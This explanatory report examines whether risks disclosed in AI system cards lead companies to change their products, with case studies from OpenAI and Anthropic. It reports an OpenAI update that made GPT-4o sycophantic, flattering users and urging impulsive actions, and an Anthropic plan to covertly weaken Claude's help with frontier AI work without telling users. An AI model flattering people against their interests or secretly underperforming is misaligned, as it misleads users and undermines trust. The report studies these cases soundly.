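# Whether risks disclosed in AI system cards lead to changes in released products

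## What system cards are and when they are written

A system card is an AI developer's public report on how it tested a model or product, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. Safeguards can include retraining the model, filtering its output, limiting who may use it or monitoring what they do with it. Some companies call the report a model card. The large AI companies now publish one with most major releases, and they often name harms they have not fully prevented. These disclosures may or may not lead to changes in the product.

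The developer writes the card, picks most of the tests, words the results and decides what to withhold. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced its July 2026 card for the GPT-5.6 models as "a detailed report of the work we did" to understand and reduce their risks before deployment. Outside specialists supply some of the findings, and a few publish their own reports.

Even a supplement to an earlier system card can cover many topics. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses training data, harmful requests, users under 18, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), health questions, invented facts and alignment (whether the model acts as its developers and users intend).

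### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of the much shorter model card, which Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a standard record to accompany a machine-learning model. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine sections they suggested: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The card was meant to fit on a page or two, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). The two worked examples were for a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. Mitchell and her co-authors wrote for people choosing or questioning a model, such as developers comparing candidates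 or regulators working out what to ask.

A model usually reaches the public as part of a system, with filters, instructions, other models and an interface between it and the user. Meta introduced system cards in February 2022 to describe that whole system. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises in the system as a whole and not just in the model. OpenAI made a similar case to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency. According to NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the company argued that a system's effects depend partly on usage rules, access controls and monitoring for abuse, and that outsiders could reasonably expect information on them. System cards came to cover safeguards for this reason, and without them a card would contain little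 to check a later product against.

There was still no common standard for what a card should contain. NTIA found that Meta broke down the training data by source in the card for its first LLaMA model, but mentioned only a new mix of public data in the card for Llama 2. Google had published a card for its PaLM 2 model but, when NTIA wrote, none for Bard, the chatbot that ran on it. The agency warned that such differences make it hard for readers to tell whether a company is being deliberately vague or lacks the information.

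### Safety frameworks and the risks they cover

A company usually states any duty to act on a test result in a separate document, called a safety framework. This is a published set of rules on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards each level of ability requires. The company sets thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability or risk that trigger a stated duty.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which applied throughout 2024, dealt only with catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or kill or severely harm many people. The company rated models low, medium, high or critical in four tracked categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In the last category, a medium rating meant that the model gave meaningful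 help to people who were already experts. A high rating meant that it gave such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or enabled an expert to develop a novel threat.

OpenAI rated each model's risk before and after safeguards, and the highest-risk category set the overall rating. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. A rise from low to medium therefore restricted neither release nor development, and OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium labels because they had no operational role. OpenAI had acknowledged in 2023 that its definitions of the levels from medium upwards were speculative.

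Much of what a card discusses is not covered by any such release rule. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives ratings for the four tracked categories. It discusses emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to or dependence on an AI system, under "Societal impacts", where OpenAI promised further study but gave no rating. Under the framework, no finding about emotional reliance, however bad, could have stopped the release as long as the four ratings stayed at medium or below.

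Companies sometimes add safeguards that no rule requires. In testing, OpenAI found that GPT-4o would on rare occasions imitate the user's voice. Voice imitation was not one of the company's tracked risk categories, but it built a filter that cuts off speech in any unapproved voice. OpenAI had publicly committed to holding the model back if a tracked risk was rated high. It could choose whether to act on any other risk.

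### The steps of a release decision

Testing starts while a model is still in training. For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave early versions to outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, and turned their findings into measurable tests and safeguards. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold.

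The staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory trials. If the model has crossed one, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, matches each with safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. The group may then recommend release, request more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

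The advisory group can only make recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2025) dates to May 2024, oversees major releases. Under the 2023 framework, the chief executive appointed the advisory group's members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. The 2025 framework does not name the members, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* noted at the time.

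Outside testers have to fit into this schedule, and it can be tight. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a group that assesses biological risks from AI gives its dates:

- 26 October 2026: SecureBio receives access to the model.
- 30 October: it sends OpenAI preliminary findings.
- 6 November: it receives updated versions.
- 13 November: it delivers its final report.
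- 17 November: OpenAI releases the model.

One preliminary finding concerned requests for help in evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. When SecureBio made these requests with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of them, though earlier pre-release models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every one. The versions with full production safeguards had always refused, so the fault was in a second layer of protection. Still, the finding led to a change in the model before release. SecureBio published its account two weeks after the launch.

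The system card comes last in this process. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its safeguards section as a public summary of the company's internal Safeguards Report, and states that the internal report informed both the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. The framework allows OpenAI to redact or summarise what it publishes. Even a card published on release day therefore records a decision that the company based on other, fuller documents.

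### The date on the GPT-4o card

The gap was much wider for GPT-4o. OpenAI announced the model in *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) on 13 May 2024 and launched it with text output only. On launch day, OpenAI said that the model did not score above medium in any tracked category, but did not give the rating for each. The system card is dated 8 August, 87 days after the launch, so it could not have informed the release of text output.

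Some of the testing behind the card took place after the model's text version was released. OpenAI reported that it ran its framework tests throughout development, with a final sweep before launch. Outside red-teaming ran from early March to late June, ending about six weeks after the text release. METR and Apollo Research, two independent organisations that test models for dangerous autonomous behaviour, also did their work after that release. A forum commentary, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, called their involvement better than nothing but argued that evaluation before deployment would have been much better.

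When OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card, the model's new voice mode was available only in a limited trial. The card is mostly about speech, and its findings could still have shaped the wider release of voice, though they came too late for the release of text. A system card can therefore come out before one feature is released and after another, so anyone who wants to know whether a company launched a product despite a known risk has to check the dates for each feature separately.

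### Publishing practice in 2026

OpenAI now publishes the cards for its main models on release day but may revise them later. The GPT-6 Astra card came out with the model on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out with its model on 17 November. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September to spell out the limits of its alignment tests, correct health-test scores affected by a misconfiguration, and add appendices on two further models and an agent product. The card's dated change log lets readers separate what the company disclosed at launch from what it added later.

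OpenAI often writes supplements for follow-up models. It issued *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October as an update on models already in use, and the addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those in two earlier cards, so readers may need all three documents to find out how that model's users were protected.

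Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the material between two kinds of report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes a single model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, with tighter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. It gives test results and verdicts under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, assesses at greater length how dangerous the company's models are, including models it has not released. Readers need both reports because in the September card Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from very low to low, and referred to the August report for the reasons.

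Other large developers are less consistent. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recorded in September 2025 that Google publishes model cards for its Gemini and Gemma models alongside separate safety documents. Meta then had 22 system cards, largely on how Facebook and Instagram rank and recommend content, with later ones for generative AI. Some cards that year were published after the models were released. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", but the company decides what counts as major.

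By September 2026, most models came with some combination of benchmark results, safety evaluations, system cards and technical reports, according to *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), which looked at a week in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models. These documents are hard to compare because the companies often test different things, and where they report the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings. Successive cards from one company are also hard to compare, though less so. OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the newest ones, because its tests and grading methods change, and that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those it launched.

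## How to check whether a disclosed risk led to a change

A system card covers many risks, and a company may act on one and leave another alone. A useful check therefore follows one disclosed risk at a time, from the card into the company's later documents. It has five steps:

1. Copy the claim word for word, and record the card's version and date.
2. Note any action the company promised, with its measure of success and its deadline if it has them.
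3. Search later system cards, release notes, policies, incident reports and court filings for a follow-up, meaning a later, publicly documented action that addresses the risk.
4. Classify the outcome.
5. Judge what caused it.

### Recording the claim and the promise

The wording of a disclosed risk determines what would count as a follow-up. For example, recording only "voice cloning" would obscure the difference between two risks in OpenAI's GPT-4o card. A fraudster might use the model to impersonate someone, and the model might accidentally imitate the user's voice. Allowing only preset voices addresses deliberate impersonation, but addressing accidental imitation requires a way to detect it.

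The version matters because companies edit cards after publishing them. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policy documents, has an entry titled *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) that lists 251 modified sentences in that card on 14 July 2026. Many of the edits only corrected spacing, punctuation or page breaks, but Anthropic also added a changelog that mentions an update of 10 July. A reader who has saved the earlier copy can compare the two and tell formatting corrections from substantive changes.

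It also helps to note which version of the model the company tested, although the card may not make this clear. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI's card reports scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for product lines. Developers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API) see dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not match the scores to a dated version, so nobody outside the company can tell which version produced them.

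Promises are often vaguer than claims. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4o card that it intended to track how well its copyright safeguards worked and refine them "over time". Almost any later work on copyright would satisfy that. It helps to decide before searching what evidence would show that such a promise was kept, to avoid reading it too generously or too harshly.

### Searching for a follow-up

The first place to look is the next system card in the same product line. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists each Claude model's release date and links to its system card. Incident reports can show whether the harm occurred after release and how the company responded. Court filings may contain internal messages and dates that a company would not otherwise publish, though each side selects what helps its case.

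Release notes are of limited use for this check. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that eight kept public release notes or changelogs. Most of these recorded new models and price changes, but only two of the nine companies explicitly marked changes relevant to safety.

Reading the cards alone can also give the wrong answer, because companies move material between documents. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored code-writing models on 20 aspects of their developers' disclosures about ethical sourcing, and compared 28 pairs of releases from the same model families. Judged by the cards alone, disclosure got much worse in 14 pairs and much better in 7. When the scores also covered documents the cards referred to, disclosure got much worse in 7 pairs and much better in 16. A safeguard that disappears from a new card may likewise have moved to a linked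 document.

Checking a safety framework for changes requires comparing the old and new texts, because companies' own summaries leave out much of what they changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments through twelve framework revisions. For each commitment in the old version, he looked for its counterpart in the new one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. He then checked whether the company had disclosed the change in its own account of the revision.

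The companies had published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. For 64% of these changes, the company did not state which commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the general type of change is enough. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document. Companies failed to identify 70% of these changes clearly, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

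Google DeepMind, for example, had a threshold for models that substantially speed up research and development, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. It then removed the number, leaving only substantial acceleration from "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu's figures depend on many judgements about wording. He used Claude models to help classify the changes and check the results, and no second person repeated the work independently. The results of these checks differed most on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64% figure is less certain than the finding that most changes were weakenings.

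### Classifying the outcome

Seven outcomes cover the possibilities:

- **Safeguard before release:** the company documents a measure against the risk that was in place when the feature reached users.
- **Restricted release:** the company limits who may use the model or which of its abilities they may use.
- **Later safeguard:** the company adds a measure after release.
- **Withdrawal:** the company takes the model or feature out of use, or cancels its release.
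- **Changed rule:** the company alters a policy, threshold or required test that covers the risk. The change may be stricter or looser, so the direction needs recording too.
- **Unchanged launch:** the release goes ahead with no documented safeguard for a risk the company has disclosed.
- **Cannot be determined:** the public documents are missing, contradictory or too vague to support any of the other outcomes.

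One risk can have several outcomes over time. A company might launch a feature unchanged, add a safeguard six months later and then loosen the rule that required it. Each outcome therefore needs a date and the name of the feature it applies to.

An "unchanged launch" entry means that a reader searched the places where a company would normally describe a safeguard and found none. The company may still have one that it never mentioned. If the company says only that it is working on unspecified measures, the better entry is "cannot be determined".

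The categories also don't show whether a safeguard works. A filter that misses half of what it should catch still counts as a safeguard before release, so reviewers should record any test results beside the outcome.

### Judging the cause

Whether finding a risk led a company to change its product is a separate question from whether publishing the finding did. For example, SecureBio's finding about DNA-order checks led OpenAI to correct GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Public reaction could not have prompted the correction, because SecureBio published its report after the launch. Companies may also fix a problem because they know they will have to report it, but outsiders can rarely tell when this happens.

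Timing is the easiest test. A change made before the finding cannot be a response to it, and a change made within days is more likely to be a response than one made two years later. When timing leaves doubt, it helps to compare the change with the risk. A filter that detects unapproved voices closely matches the risk that a model will imitate its users' voices, but a release note about "safety improvements" would fit almost any risk.

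The company's own account is valuable when it names the finding and was written at the time of the change. But the company is an interested party, and may prefer to credit its own testing for a change it made under outside pressure.

The last test is to look for other possible causes of the change, such as press coverage, user complaints, lawsuits and new laws. There are usually more of these when the gap between disclosure and change is longer. Sometimes the disclosure itself causes them, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

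Anthropic released that model on Tuesday 9 June. It disclosed in the system card that it would detect requests aimed at developing the most advanced language models and make Claude less effective at them without telling the user. *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (The News International, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, was among the critics who called this "secret sabotage". By Thursday, Anthropic had apologised and *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) had reported the reversal.

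Anthropic said it would now pass such requests openly to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, as it already did for requests about cybersecurity and biology. The programmer Simon Willison, who had followed the dispute on his blog, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction.

All four tests suggest that publication caused this change. It came within two days and removed the secrecy that critics had objected to, and Anthropic admitted making "the wrong tradeoff". The outcry was also a cause, but it was about a passage in the system card, and users would have struggled to discover a deliberately hidden measure so quickly on their own. However, Anthropic had disclosed a safeguard, and the reversal made it visible without removing it, so the case is weaker evidence that publishing an unsolved risk leads a company to solve it.

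### How the public record can mislead

Companies sometimes fix a problem without announcing it. They can change a filter, a model's standing instructions or which model answers a request, all under the same product name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the safety evaluation. Sidhpurwala and colleagues found only a few system cards that record failures and fixes after release.

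A company can look less responsive than it was if it doesn't announce a fix, or more careful than it is if it removes a safeguard without saying so. Outside testing could catch some of these changes, but six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses broadly enough to discourage such testing. Abraham scored the companies using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked the evidence, so their results show what outsiders can verify but not what the companies track internally.

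A study limited to published system cards will undercount models withdrawn before release, because a company that cancels a model over a test result usually publishes no card for it. The strongest possible response to a risk may therefore leave no public record. Anthropic's risk reports are a partial exception because they cover some unreleased models.

Companies also rename tests or drop them. If a risk is missing from the next card, the company may have solved it, moved it to another document or stopped measuring it. A better score may come from an easier test. The old text may also be hard to find. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a framework document but kept the same web address or version label, and two of those replacements included material changes.

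The last bias is that well-known cases include too many failures, because journalists and lawyers look into products that have hurt someone and have little reason to write about safeguards that work. One remedy is to classify every risk in a single card, including the mundane ones.

### The GPT-4o card item by item

OpenAI's GPT-4o card suits this exercise because it lists safeguards and scores for many of the risks it discloses. The table describes the situation when OpenAI published the card, before the wider release of voice. The "release" in "safeguard before release" is that wider release.

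| Disclosed risk | Documented action | Reported result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking in an unauthorized voice | Preset voices; a filter that cuts off other voices | Recall of 1.0 | Safeguard before release |
| Identifying people by their voice | Training to refuse | Correct refusals up from 0.83 to 0.98 | Safeguard before release |
| Unfounded or sensitive inferences about a speaker | Training to refuse or hedge | Correct handling up from 0.60 to 0.84 | Safeguard before release |
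| Worse performance for some accents | Training on varied voices | Slightly but not significantly worse than on preset voices | Safeguard before release |
| Disallowed content in speech | Existing refusal training; a filter on transcripts | Two conflicting sets of scores | Safeguard before release |
| Erotic or violent speech | A filter on transcripts of users' requests | None | Safeguard before release |
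| Copyrighted audio | Training to refuse; music filters; no singing during the trial | None | Safeguard before release |
| Weaker safeguards in noisy audio; spoken misinformation; non-native accents in other languages | Safeguards "nascent or still in development" | None for the safeguards | Cannot be determined |
| Emotional reliance | A plan for further study | None | Provisionally, unchanged launch |

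The voice filter has the best score. The model itself could still produce another voice, but OpenAI reported that the filter caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice in internal tests. Its recall, the share of real problems it caught, was 1.0 both in English and in other languages. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so some alarms were false. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter ended more non-English conversations than necessary.

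The filter was probably a response to what OpenAI found in testing. It closely matches the fault, and OpenAI presented it as the remedy. OpenAI might have limited GPT-4o to preset voices whatever the testers found, because it had already identified similar risks in Voice Engine, its tool for generating synthetic speech. Reaction to the card could not have prompted either measure, since both were in place before OpenAI published it.

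OpenAI wanted the model to refuse to identify a person from their voice alone, but still to name the speaker of a famous quotation. The share of correct refusals rose from 0.83 in an early version to 0.98 in the deployed one, and the share of correct answers to permitted questions rose from 0.70 to 0.83. If the model had only become more likely to refuse, its score on the permitted questions would have fallen. The deployed version still wrongly refused about one in six permitted questions.

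The safeguard against inferences about speakers left more of the problem unsolved. OpenAI trained the model to refuse questions that no one can answer from a voice, such as how intelligent the speaker is, and to hedge when asked about an accent. The share of test questions the model handled correctly rose from 0.60 to 0.84, so it still handled about one in six wrongly. OpenAI reported only a combined score, so readers cannot tell whether most of the remaining errors were failures to refuse or to hedge. It also did not name a score that the model had to reach before release.

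For erotic and violent speech, the filter checks a transcript of the user's request. In a note added to the web copy, OpenAI said it had not designed these measures for wordless sounds such as moans, screams or gunshots, though there was some evidence that the model refused to make sound effects in general. The filter counts as a safeguard before release, but it covers only part of the risk.

### Two copies of the same card

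OpenAI published the card on its website and as a PDF on arXiv, a public server for research papers. Both copies have the same date, but the table in the PDF's main text gives lower safety scores for disallowed content than the web copy does. The PDF's appendix agrees with the web copy.

| Test | PDF, main text | PDF appendix and web copy |
|---|---|---|
| Text output is not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.99 |
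| Audio output is not unsafe | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| Text: no needless refusal | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Audio: no needless refusal | 0.82 | 0.91 |

In the main text of the GPT-4o system card's PDF, speech looks slightly less safe than writing, with 7% of audio answers unsafe. In the web copy, speech looks slightly safer and almost no answers are unsafe. OpenAI does not explain the difference. The PDF's appendix agrees with the web copy, which suggests that the PDF's main table is wrong, perhaps left over from a draft. Anyone comparing GPT-4o with a later model could find an improvement or a decline depending on which copy they used.

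The two copies also differ in smaller ways. The PDF lists 86 tasks in METR's tests of autonomous behaviour, and the web copy lists 77. OpenAI's closing list of subjects for further research includes "risks related to anthropomorphism and emotional overreliance" in the PDF, but the matching item in the web copy mentions only "impacts related to anthropomorphism of AI" (attributing human traits to an AI system). Both copies include the longer passage on emotional reliance.

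### Emotional reliance and the value of a warning

In that passage, OpenAI reported that people testing GPT-4o had used language that might show they were forming a bond with it, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these instances appeared benign but that it was necessary to keep investigating how such effects might develop over longer periods. It suggested that a humanlike voice could increase misplaced trust, and that a model which remembers details and completes tasks could encourage dependence. It added that social contact with the model might help lonely people but might also affect healthy relationships.

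OpenAI did not say how many testers spoke this way or how often. It did not define what level of attachment would be a problem or describe any safeguard against it. It said only that it intended "to further study the potential for emotional reliance", and gave no method, deadline or promise to publish. A study would have met that commitment even if the product stayed the same. The launch is therefore provisionally recorded as unchanged, though later documents could show otherwise. OpenAI eventually made emotional reliance part of its release testing.

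Launching a product unchanged after disclosing a risk does not prove negligence, because a warning can be useful even if the developer changes nothing. A few remarks from testers were weak grounds for redesigning a product, but they gave outside researchers a reason to study the question. Some warnings are meant for people other than the developer. For example, a model card's warning against using the model in place of professional legal advice lets a company building a legal service add human review or choose another model.

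A warning is a weaker substitute for a safeguard when the people at risk are unlikely to see it. A business choosing a model may well read its system card, but someone growing attached to a chatbot probably won't. The severity of the harm and the strength of the evidence also matter, and both can change after the card comes out.

Most model cards do not describe the model's risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,181 model cards collected in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. Only 64,116 of them, or 14%, had a section on risks or limitations, down from 17% in a 2022 collection. Of those sections, 96% were exact duplicates of others, and about 85% had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the default template unfilled.

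The researchers used GPT-4o to extract and sort the risks, and checked samples of its work by hand. They found 37,401 mentions of risks, which they reduced to 2,863 distinct risks. Their category for overreliance and loss of human agency includes emotional attachment, but also many other risks, such as dependence on AI in healthcare. It made up less than 2% of the distinct risks and 0.6% of all mentions. The same category made up 7% of the risks in a collection drawn from research and policy frameworks, and 2% of the incidents in a database built from news reports.

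These figures are weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic writes its cards, because Hugging Face hosts many small projects and adapted versions of other people's models. The incident database is also biased, since news reports may miss harms that develop slowly. But the study points to a limit of the whole method. The check starts from a disclosed risk, so it can't record an unchanged launch for a developer that discloses nothing. Counting unchanged launches would therefore make that developer look better than a company that published its doubts.

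## How emotional reliance went from a warning to a release test

When OpenAI warned about emotional reliance in August 2024, it promised only to study it further. It began that research within months. But it had no release test for emotional reliance until October 2025. By then, it had withdrawn a ChatGPT update because it flattered users and had launched a new model, GPT-5.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
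|---|---|
| 8 August 2024 | Published the warning in the GPT-4o system card |
| October–November 2024 | Gathered conversations and survey answers on emotional use of ChatGPT |
| Early 2025 | Published the results with the MIT Media Lab |
| 24–28 April 2025 | Launched a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then began to withdraw it |
| 2 May 2025 | Admitted that its work on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process |
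| August 2025 | Launched GPT-5 without an emotional reliance test |
| 3 October 2025 | Updated ChatGPT's default model to handle distress and attachment better |
| 27 October 2025 | Published the first test scores and made the test standard for later releases |

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI carried out the promised research with the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reported an analysis of how people were already using the product and a randomized trial. The tools for the analysis drew partly on data from the GPT-4o red-teaming that had led to the warning.

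To avoid having anyone read private conversations, the researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each of which had a language model answer one question about a conversation. Five of the questions were broad, such as whether the conversation suggested loneliness or dependence on ChatGPT. If the model answered yes to a broad question, it went on to narrower ones, such as whether the user had expressed affection or ChatGPT had used a pet name.

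Phang and colleagues first tried the classifiers on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. People may choose voice when they already want to talk about something personal, so this difference doesn't necessarily confirm OpenAI's worry about humanlike voices. The classifiers also flagged ChatGPT's older voice mode, which read out written answers, slightly more often than the newer one, in which a single model handled speech directly. The researchers suggested that users were not yet used to the new mode.

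The main analysis covered more than 3 million conversations. It compared a random sample of people who used the new voice mode with heavy users, defined as anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on a given day. The heavy users' conversations generally contained more emotional cues, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of those cues.

The study also included a survey, which drew 4,076 replies, 1,743 from heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, though only a minority of each group held these views. They also reported slightly more distress when the model's voice or personality changed. The survey had a selection problem because answering was optional and it appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while the new voice mode had at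 first been available only on phones.

In the trial, 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days, with different instructions on how to use it. They had 31,857 conversations and answered questions on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. After the researchers adjusted for time spent using ChatGPT, people with a voice version had better emotional wellbeing than those with text. People who used ChatGPT for longer or were lonelier at the start tended to have worse outcomes. In both studies, the heaviest users, such as those in the top tenth, showed more signs of dependence and reported less social contact.

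The trial assigned people to a version of ChatGPT but did not assign how much they used it, so the link between heavy use and dependence could mean either that long hours with a chatbot make people dependent or that people who are becoming dependent spend longer with it. The conversation analysis covered only English, and the classifiers made some mistakes. Four weeks is also a short time to study a risk that OpenAI warned might develop over longer periods.

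Still, the results gave OpenAI a reason to look beyond the average user. Most people in the sample used ChatGPT for neutral or practical purposes, so a test that averaged everyone's reactions could easily miss harm to the small group who used it most intensely.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI relied on that kind of average a few weeks later. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered or agreed with users against their interests or the facts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

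The problem started in training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. A signal might reflect whether an answer is correct or whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

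Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

The update then went through review, where it generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of people on the old one. But some of the expert testers who try each model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no release test for it.

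The company therefore had to weigh good scores and satisfied users against a few testers' impressions. It launched, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each conversation. On Monday the company started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

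OpenAI published its detailed account on 2 May, almost nine months after the warning in the GPT-4o card. It wrote that it had research under way on emotional reliance, but "those efforts haven't yet become part of the deployment process". The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. A model could pass all these tests and still harm ordinary users by being too agreeable.

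The company promised to start treating behaviour issues, such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It would do so even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or testers' impressions. It was already adding sycophancy tests to its release process, but it set no date for adding tests for emotional reliance.

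A reader following only system cards would have missed this episode. OpenAI wrote cards for big launches, and this was an update to a model already in use. The company had expected the update's effect to be subtle and had not announced it proactively. It promised to explain known limitations when announcing such updates in future.

### The October 2025 test

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists less sycophancy among the model's advances, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. But the company had no release test for emotional reliance when it launched the model. In the card, it said only that it was working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress.

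OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, set out the company's plans for the next 120 days. OpenAI promised to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to introduce parental controls within a month. On 3 October it updated the default model, GPT-5 Instant.

OpenAI published the test scores on 27 October in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In the new emotional reliance test, a separate language model grades whether a model's reply breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. The 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant, which OpenAI tested retrospectively, scored 0.507, so almost half of its replies broke the policy. The 3 October version scored 0.976.

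OpenAI described the work behind the update in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Its staff first defined good and bad replies. They distinguished healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped over several months, for instance by writing ideal replies, rating the models' answers or advising on the approach.

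In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they would rather talk to an AI than to real people. The retrained model thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to what other people offer, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* contrasts this approach with the company's earlier push to make ChatGPT more empathetic and humanlike.

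OpenAI's headline claim was that poor responses had fallen by 65–80%. The range covers several problems. The estimate was 65% for conversations about psychosis or mania, 65% for self-harm and suicide, and about 80% for emotional reliance. These figures come from real ChatGPT use. OpenAI also gave two other measures for emotional reliance:

| Measure | Compared with | Change in poor replies |
|---|---|---|
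| Automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 of 15 August | Down about 95% |
| Estimate from real use | GPT-5 of 15 August | Down about 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies | GPT-4o | Down 42% |

The first figure follows from the scores in the addendum, where the share of failing replies fell from 49.3% to 2.4%. The clinicians saw a much smaller improvement, which the different baseline cannot easily explain. If the August version of GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o on emotional reliance, as OpenAI had said, a comparison with GPT-4o should have shown a larger drop. The clinicians may have judged different conversations or applied a stricter standard, but their result is a reason not to take the automated score as the size of the improvement.

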